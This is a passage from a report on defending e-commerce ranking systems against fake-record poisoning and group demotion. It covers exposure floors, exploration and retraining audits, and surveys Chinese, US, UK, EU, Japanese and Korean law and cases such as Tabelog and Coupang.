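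A penalty on unequal exposure per unit of merit has the weakness described at the start when it is applied to sellers, because false records also lower the group's apparent merit. An exposure floor avoids this by guaranteeing the group a minimum share of attention, whatever the model has learned. If new sellers normally get half of all views, a floor of 40% limits their loss to a fifth of their usual views.

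The floor protects the group's total share of views but not each member's. Shoppers lose out if the group's goods really are worse. The floor also gives established sellers a reason to pose as new ones. If fifty established sellers each opened a second shop and the platform divided the floor equally, the genuine new sellers would be guaranteed only 20% of views instead of 40%. Platforms can check membership against business registrations or payment records, but an honest seller without the right papers would lose the protection.

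### Fresh visits for low-ranked sellers

With random exploration, the platform ignores the model on a small share of visits and orders the products at random. These visits produce new data that can correct the records of demoted products. In the two-product example from the section on proofs, early false clicks kept the better product out of the top position.

If the platform had chosen the top product at random in 1% of visits, the better product would have regained the top position after about 14,000 visits, and the total loss would have been about 10,000 clicks instead of 500,000. This assumes, as the example does, that the fake users leave early. If they stay, they will make some of the visits in which the top product is chosen at random.

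Exploration is slower when purchases are rare. To have a good chance of noticing that a group's learned rate of 4.17% should be 5%, a platform would need about 10,000 random visits to each of the two groups. If 1% of traffic is used for exploration, that takes two million visits in total. A large marketplace could collect them quickly, but a specialist shop might need years. During exploration, some shoppers see products they don't want, and the sellers who would have had those places lose sales.

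### An audit after each retraining

A platform can check for group demotion whenever it retrains, using data that outsiders don't have:

1. Run the previous model and the new one on the same sample of searches, with the same products, and calculate each group's share of exposure.
2. Compare any fall with the usual variation between one model and the next.
3. If the fall is unusually large, take out the records that detectors consider suspect and retrain with the same settings, several times.
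4. As a control, put the suspect records back, take out the same number of other records from the same group with the same outcomes, and retrain again.
5. Calculate how much of the loss each removal reverses:

share reversed = (exposure after removal − exposure under the new model) ÷ (exposure under the previous model − exposure under the new model)

If new sellers' exposure falls from 50% to 30% and returns to 48% when the suspect records are removed, removing them has reversed 90% of the loss. The gap therefore depends on those records, but they may still be genuine. In the new-seller illustration, the model uses only the group's totals, so removing any 2,000 visits without a purchase would close the gap, whether the visitors were real or fake. The control would therefore produce the same recovery.

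A real decline in quality can look like an attack. If new sellers begin to deliver late, genuine customers will look at their products and leave without buying. A detector that treats a burst of such visits as suspicious will flag those customers, and retraining without them will restore the sellers to a rank they no longer deserve. An attack is more likely if the suspect accounts share devices or payment cards, since late deliveries wouldn't cause that. Random visits, return rates and test purchases can also show whether the goods or the service got worse.

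The audit can also miss a real attack. Suppose the detectors find 1,800 of the 2,000 false visits, but the remaining 200 still give new sellers a slightly lower score than otherwise identical established sellers. The order then doesn't change, and new sellers' exposure doesn't recover. Comparing the models' scores as well as their rankings would show that most of the score gap had gone.

### Removal and retraining after an attack

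Once a platform has confirmed an attack, it has to delete the false records from the training data and recalculate every figure that used them, including the provisional sales figures that Amazon's system assigns to new products based on their substitutes. Many platforms already retrain regularly, so an attack found early may require just one extra training run and the staff time to check it. A defence such as PORE needs far more computation because it trains thousands of recommenders.

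An attack found late has already changed what genuine customers do. In the new-seller illustration, a ranker that counts total sales would still put the new sellers lower after the platform deleted the false visits, because they sold less while they were demoted. Returning to an older model would avoid this, but the platform would lose everything it has since learned about new products and changing tastes. The platform could instead give the demoted sellers extra exposure for a time, but this would take sales from competitors who may have had no part in the attack.

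The platform should also keep a separate copy of the records it removes. If a customer or seller later proves that a record was genuine, the platform can restore it at the next retraining.

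## Competition and consumer law on manipulated rankings

A platform can delete false records and retrain its model, but only a court or regulator can make an attacker compensate a seller for lost customers. Most of the applicable laws forbid particular deceptions, such as fake reviews, and few mention ranking models. A seller or regulator therefore seldom has to prove what a model learned, but must prove who arranged the false records and, in a claim for damages, how much the victim lost. The defendant may be the rival who ordered the records, the broker who supplied them or the platform that relied on them.

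### China's rule against attacks on other sellers

China has the most direct rules. According to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Countering Unfair Competition*, the latest revision of that law took effect on 15 October 2025. The fourth paragraph of Article 13 forbids businesses to abuse platform rules by directing false transactions, false reviews or malicious returns at other businesses, or to instruct someone else to do so. As translated in National Law Review's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the conduct must also damage the other businesses' lawful interests and disrupt market competition.

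Wei (2025), in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, prints the old and new Chinese texts side by side. The 2019 version did not have the paragraph that lists the forbidden acts. In Chinese, the list ends with a term meaning "and the like", which the translation leaves out. False infringement complaints aren't on the list, but a court could treat them as similar acts.

An attacker faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan under Article 29, or 1 million to 5 million in serious cases. Brushing for one's own goods falls under Article 9, which has a lower maximum of 2 million yuan. Article 12 separately forbids false information that damages another business's reputation. The old version of that article protected only competitors, but the new one protects any other business, so an attacker can't escape liability by showing that the victim sells different goods.

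Brokers are liable under Article 9 if they help another business mislead customers by organising false transactions or, since the revision, false reviews. The websites that sold fake orders to Taobao shops fit this description. Article 9 fits less well when a broker supplies bad reviews of a client's rival, because the client isn't advertising anything. Article 13 could apply instead, since the broker is a business that carried out the attack itself.

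Article 21 requires platforms to set rules on fair competition, handle complaints, act when they discover unfair competition between their sellers, keep the relevant records and report the case to the local regulator. The law sets no specific fine for ignoring these duties, but any business that breaks the law and causes damage can face a civil claim.

Compensation is the weakest remedy for victims. Under Article 22, a seller can claim its actual loss or the attacker's profit, plus the reasonable cost of stopping the attack. If neither amount can be proved, a court may award up to 5 million yuan, but only for copied branding or stolen trade secrets. The umbrella seller in Zhejiang would have to show how much of his lost profit came from the false records. The attacker's profit might be no easier to prove, since the seller's lost customers probably went to many shops.

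It is also uncertain how far Article 13 covers data poisoning. The attacker in the Nanjing case plainly abused platform rules by exploiting a rule against fake sales, but someone who feeds false clicks to a learned ranker may not trigger any rule. A court might apply another paragraph of the article, which forbids using data and algorithms to disrupt online services that other businesses provide. A seller who lost rank because of false records about someone else would face a further difficulty, because nobody directed a transaction, review or return at that seller.

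The market regulator had already issued more detailed rules, the Interim Provisions on Online Anti-Unfair Competition, which took effect in September 2024. They describe reverse brushing almost exactly as it happened in Nanjing, as frequent, large-scale purchases or good reviews meant to make the platform lower a rival's search rank or remove its goods. They also cover mass orders that the buyer never pays for and mass purchases followed by returns. Mondaq's *China's Revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law to Take Effect Oct 15 2025* says the revised law takes the same approach.

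A limited search found no published decision under the new paragraph of Article 13. Article 16 allows investigators to search premises, copy business records and, with approval from a senior official, check bank accounts. Bank records may show who paid for an attack. Article 40 extends the law to conduct abroad that harms businesses or consumers in China.

### A contract to bury bad search results

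A Shanghai court considered the demotion of search results in a contract dispute. Caixin Global's *Citing Competition Campaign, Shanghai Judge Says Hiding Negative Search Results Is Illegal* (2021) reports that a public relations firm hired an IT company for 67,300 yuan to improve a brand's standing on the search engine Baidu and on a question-and-answer site. One clause required that no obvious negative content about the brand appear in Baidu's first five pages of results for 30 days.

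The IT company published favourable content and inflated that content's view counts so that it would outrank the criticism. It also linked the critical pages to pages that Baidu had already downgraded, so that the search engine would group them together and rank them all lower. This resembles the reverse bandwagon attack described earlier. The company also complained to the sites that had published the criticism.

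The public relations firm sued because the work was incomplete. The Changning District People's Court declared the clause invalid, finding that the first two methods misled users and harmed other businesses. The judge did not object to the complaints. The court ordered the IT company to return 30,500 of the 48,500 yuan it had received and let it keep the rest for lawful services.

The ruling makes it risky to pay in advance for this kind of service in China, because a client may be unable to enforce the contract. The people who wrote the buried criticism gain nothing from it, since they weren't parties to the case. Two lawyers told Caixin Global that the decision doesn't bind other courts. The court did not need to establish what had changed inside Baidu's ranking system.

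### Fake-review laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Western rules focus on reviews. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect in October 2024. Section 465.2 forbids a business to write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. The ban covers brokers, as well as sellers who write false reviews of a rival. A business that buys false reviews of its own products is liable if it knew or should have known that they were false.

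Section 465.4 forbids paying for reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion, whether positive or negative. Its wording therefore also covers paying for bad reviews of a competitor. Section 465.8 deals with buying and selling fake followers, likes and views that misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes.

A platform isn't liable under section 465.2 merely for hosting other people's reviews. The rule has no provision on fake orders or malicious returns, so the Commission would have to pursue those under its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. The rule also doesn't give an injured seller a right to sue, so the seller would have to sue under another law, such as the federal statute on false advertising.

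Platforms must do more under British law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans people from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and from offering services that arrange them. It also bans a business from publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. A platform can therefore break the law without knowing that any particular review is false. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

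Google and Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings in January and June 2025, after an investigation under older consumer law. Both promised stronger measures to detect and remove fake reviews, and penalties for the businesses and reviewers responsible. Google also promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that have used fake reviews. A rival could trigger one of these warnings, just as it could trigger a Yelp alert. Amazon also promised to act against sellers who attach one product's good reviews to a different product. The undertakings commit the companies to procedures, and the authority did not find that either had broken the law.

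Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, according to Osborne. The Bureau has made no finding.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products. It also bans them from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. The directive protects consumers, so a seller attacked by a rival usually has to rely on national unfair-competition law.

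The Digital Services Act adds duties for very large platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess certain systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and consumer protection, and consider how deliberate manipulation of their service contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by changing their recommender systems. A platform could therefore be at fault for ignoring a known weakness even if outsiders supplied all the false records.

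The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, to investigate how the company had dealt with coordinated attempts to manipulate its recommender system. The case concerns political content, and ordinary sabotage between sellers might not be serious enough to count as a systemic risk. Sellers may get more practical help from Article 23, which requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones.

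### Telling sellers how ranking works without helping attackers

Sellers need to know why they rank where they do, but the same information helps attackers. Article 5 of the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation addresses both concerns. Marketplaces must set out in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why those matter more than others. They don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" make it possible to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

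Suppose a marketplace ranks kettles mainly by recent sales and returns. It could satisfy the duty without revealing much by telling sellers that both count, and that sales count more because they indicate demand. If it added that the ranker counts at most 60 orders a day and ignores accounts less than 90 days old, an attacker would know how quickly to place orders and how long to wait before using new accounts.

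The test of reasonable certainty is strict, so a platform can't refuse to explain its ranking merely because someone might misuse the explanation. But it is hard to judge which details are harmless to disclose. Withholding details also gives a ranker limited protection, since some of the simulated strategies described earlier worked well with public or partial data.

Article 5 also helps victims of false complaints. If a search engine demotes or removes a website because of a third party's notice, it must let the website's owner see the notice's contents.

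In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws had largely overtaken it. Japan has had similar rules since February 2021, which require designated platforms to disclose the main factors behind their rankings to both sellers and users, according to NLI Research Institute (2022).

Platforms can disclose a ranking algorithm to the authorities while keeping it secret from the public. The Digital Services Act allows regulators to ask very large platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. In the Tabelog case in Japan, the court discussed the algorithm in its judgment, but long passages of that discussion are blacked out in the published version.

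### Tabelog and the restaurant chains

Tabelog is a Japanese restaurant site that scores restaurants out of five from customers' reviews, giving more weight to certain reviewers. On 21 May 2019 its operator, Kakaku.com, changed the scoring. Jones Day's *Algorithm Change Violates Japanese Antitrust Law* (2022) reports that the change favoured small, family-run places and lowered the scores of Hanryumura, a Korean barbecue chain with 21 restaurants, by 0.2 points on average. Hanryumura sued.

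Tabelog itself defined the group that its adjustment affected, whereas in most cases of suspected group demotion someone would first have to prove that the model treated the group differently. According to the appeal judgment, published by Courts of Japan, Tabelog classed restaurants as a chain if they shared a name and an operator and had at least two branches. The adjustment covered franchises but not fast-food outlets or family restaurants. Tabelog did not tell the affected restaurants about it.

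Hanryumura had more difficulty proving its loss. It said customers who came through Tabelog accounted for an average of 31% of its monthly sales, and that evening visitors had fallen from at least 3,000 to around 2,000 after the change. It also blamed the change for restaurant closures from 2020, when the pandemic was keeping diners away. Kakaku.com replied that three of the closed restaurants had lost only 0.07, 0.07 and 0.01 rating points.

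The Tokyo District Court asked Japan's competition authority for its opinion in a case about restaurant scores on a site run by Kakaku.com. According to slides from a 2024 seminar at SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, the authority accepted that the scores were part of the business relationship between the site and its restaurants. In June 2022 the court found that Kakaku.com had abused its superior bargaining position over restaurants, which depended on the site too heavily to refuse its terms.

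The court put the loss at 1.6 million yen a month and awarded two years' worth, or 38.4 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *食べログ評価下げ「優越地位乱用」 独禁法違反、3840万円賠償命令* (2022). That was about 6% of the 639 million yen Hanryumura had claimed. The court refused to order Tabelog to stop using the adjustment, partly because diners don't choose restaurants by score alone.

On appeal, Kakaku.com disclosed that it had also introduced a new scoring method on the same day. Hanryumura doubted this because the company had not mentioned it at the first trial, but the Tokyo High Court believed the company. The court accepted that publishing the algorithm could lead restaurants to game their scores, so the company had been entitled to reveal only part of it. It then assessed all the changes together instead of judging the adjustment for chains on its own.

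In January 2024 the High Court cancelled the award. Nordot reports that the court agreed Tabelog had the stronger position but found no abuse. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Hanryumura's appeal on 5 March 2026, making the High Court's decision final. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei described the case as apparently the first final ruling on whether a restaurant review site's algorithm change was justified.

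As part of the 2019 change, Kakaku.com adjusted reviewers' influence because its existing controls no longer caught every planted review. Hanryumura argued that almost all the restaurants affected by this defence were chains. The final outcome shows that a platform can lower a whole group's scores without breaking Japanese competition law, even when the group proves it did so.

### Coupang's own goods

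In Korea, the main dispute is about whether customers were misled. Coupang, the country's largest online shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants. *Coupang’s Rocket Delivery faces antitrust fine* (Hwang, 2024) reports findings that the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced in June 2024. The commission found that, from February 2019, Coupang moved its own-brand products and goods it had bought for resale to the top of its "Coupang Ranking". Coupang had told customers that the ranking reflected objective indicators such as sales and consumer preferences.

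The commission also objected to reviews that Coupang employees had written for the company's own-brand products. Coupang answered that the commission's guidelines allow such reviews and that shoppers need some information about new products. It described its ranking as ordinary product placement, like a shop choosing what to put on its shelves.

The commission relied on the promoted goods' higher positions and increased sales to show an effect. This is evidence that Coupang's goods gained exposure that other sellers lost. It doesn't show how the goods compared in quality, because the higher positions themselves affected sales.

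Hwang puts the fine at 140 billion won. Daum News' *Coupang appeals record $121 million fine for alleged search manipulation* puts it at 162.8 billion and reports that Coupang's own-brand subsidiary filed a challenge at the Seoul High Court on 5 September 2024. Lee's (2025) *Coupang defends search rankings, rejects KFTC claims of unfair inducement* reports that Coupang argued at a hearing on 12 June 2025 that consumer preferences had guided its search results. A limited search found no judgment since then.

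A later ruling in a similar case has improved Coupang's prospects. In 2021 the commission fined the search company Naver 26.6 billion won for changing its shopping algorithm between 2012 and 2020 (IFLR, *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*). The Seoul High Court upheld the decision, but on 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that a platform has wide discretion to design its search according to its own values and business strategy. It also held that favouring its own goods, or not publishing how the algorithm works, is not enough by itself to prove deception.

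Three weeks later, the Supreme Court of Korea ruled on a second case, about video search. It sent back the part Naver had lost and dismissed the commission's appeal. Coupang can still lose, because its claim that the ranking followed objective indicators may have been false. But the commission will probably need better evidence of what shoppers believed and how the ranking misled them.

### Separating an outsider's attack from a platform's choice

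In the Tabelog and Coupang cases, everyone knew that the platform controlled the ranking. But when a group's rank falls without explanation, an authority first has to find out whether the platform changed its system or outsiders changed the data. A platform accused of favouritism has reason to blame fake accounts, and one that has failed to stop fake accounts has reason to say that the fall came from a deliberate improvement to its system.

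Logs are the natural starting point. If the fall began on the day engineers changed a setting, while clicks and orders continued as normal, the platform's decision is the more likely cause. If the settings stayed the same and the fall followed a burst of unusual orders and a scheduled retraining, an attack is more likely. In the Tabelog case, the High Court used Kakaku.com's documents to establish what had changed on 21 May 2019. But the company had chosen what to disclose and when, so an authority should secure complete logs before the platform knows which explanation would help its case.

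A before-and-after comparison measures the fall. To allow for changes that affect everyone, the authority can subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = (group's score after − before) − (comparison group's score after − before)

If chains fall from 3.50 to 3.30 while similar independent restaurants fall from 3.50 to 3.45, the effect is −0.15 points. This figure doesn't identify the cause, since either an attack or a new setting could produce it.

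Controlled tests can measure how a change in rank affects a seller. In its Google Shopping decision of 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in search results and displaying its own prominently. Drawing partly on click experiments, the Commission concluded that moving the first result to third place cut that result's clicks by about half. The experiments measured the harm from a lower rank but did not have to establish who had caused it, because Google had designed the demotion.

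The most direct method is to rerun the ranker without the disputed records, as in the retraining audit described earlier. An authority would have to rerun the ranker under both the old and the new settings to separate the effect of an attack from that of the platform's own decision. The table gives hypothetical results for new sellers' share of exposure.

| Settings | Without the disputed records | With the disputed records |
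|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 42% |
| New | 46% | 30% |

Of the total fall of 20 points, the disputed records alone would have caused 8 and the new settings alone 4. The other 8 arise only when the two occur together, perhaps because the new settings gave more weight to refunds while an attacker was arranging false ones. A court would have to decide who is responsible for this combined effect.

Published cases have used some of these methods, but only to examine what a platform did:

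| Method | What it can establish | Use in a published case |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model logs | What changed, and when | Tabelog, from documents the operator supplied |
| Before-and-after comparison | Size and timing of the fall | Tabelog and Google Shopping |
| Controlled test | Effect of position on clicks | Google Shopping |
| Rerunning the ranker without disputed records | How much of the fall depends on those records | None found; only proposed |

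Rerunning a ranker requires the old code, the old data and a great deal of computing power. Even after rerunning it, an authority would need evidence, such as payment records or messages, that the disputed records were false and came from a rival.

### Poisoning by a dominant firm

Competition law forbids a dominant firm from excluding rivals by improper means, under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU and section 2 of the Sherman Act in the United States. Buying false records about a competitor is clearly not competition on the merits, so the argument would mostly be about dominance and effect. The authority would have to define a market, show that the firm dominated it, and show that the poisoning could weaken competition there rather than just hurt one seller.

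A limited search found no authority or court that has ruled that poisoning a ranking model is this kind of exclusion. Google Shopping treats loss of visibility in a ranking as a way to shut out rivals, but it is only a partial precedent because Google controlled that ranking. Tabelog is less useful because Japan's rule on superior bargaining positions covers firms that do business with each other, and a poisoner usually has no dealings with the victim except through fake orders.

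Most sabotage between sellers would fail the test for abuse of dominance. Even if a firm with 70% of kettle sales attacks one small competitor, many others may remain. A regulator would find it simpler to punish the false orders, and China's Article 13 doesn't require dominance.

Group demotion would make a stronger case. If the same firm placed false records with five new kettle sellers and the ranker then demoted all fifty recent entrants, the firm could keep them all out of view by attacking only five. The authority would have to prove that the damage had spread to sellers the firm never attacked, which would require the platform's data and probably a rerun of its ranker.
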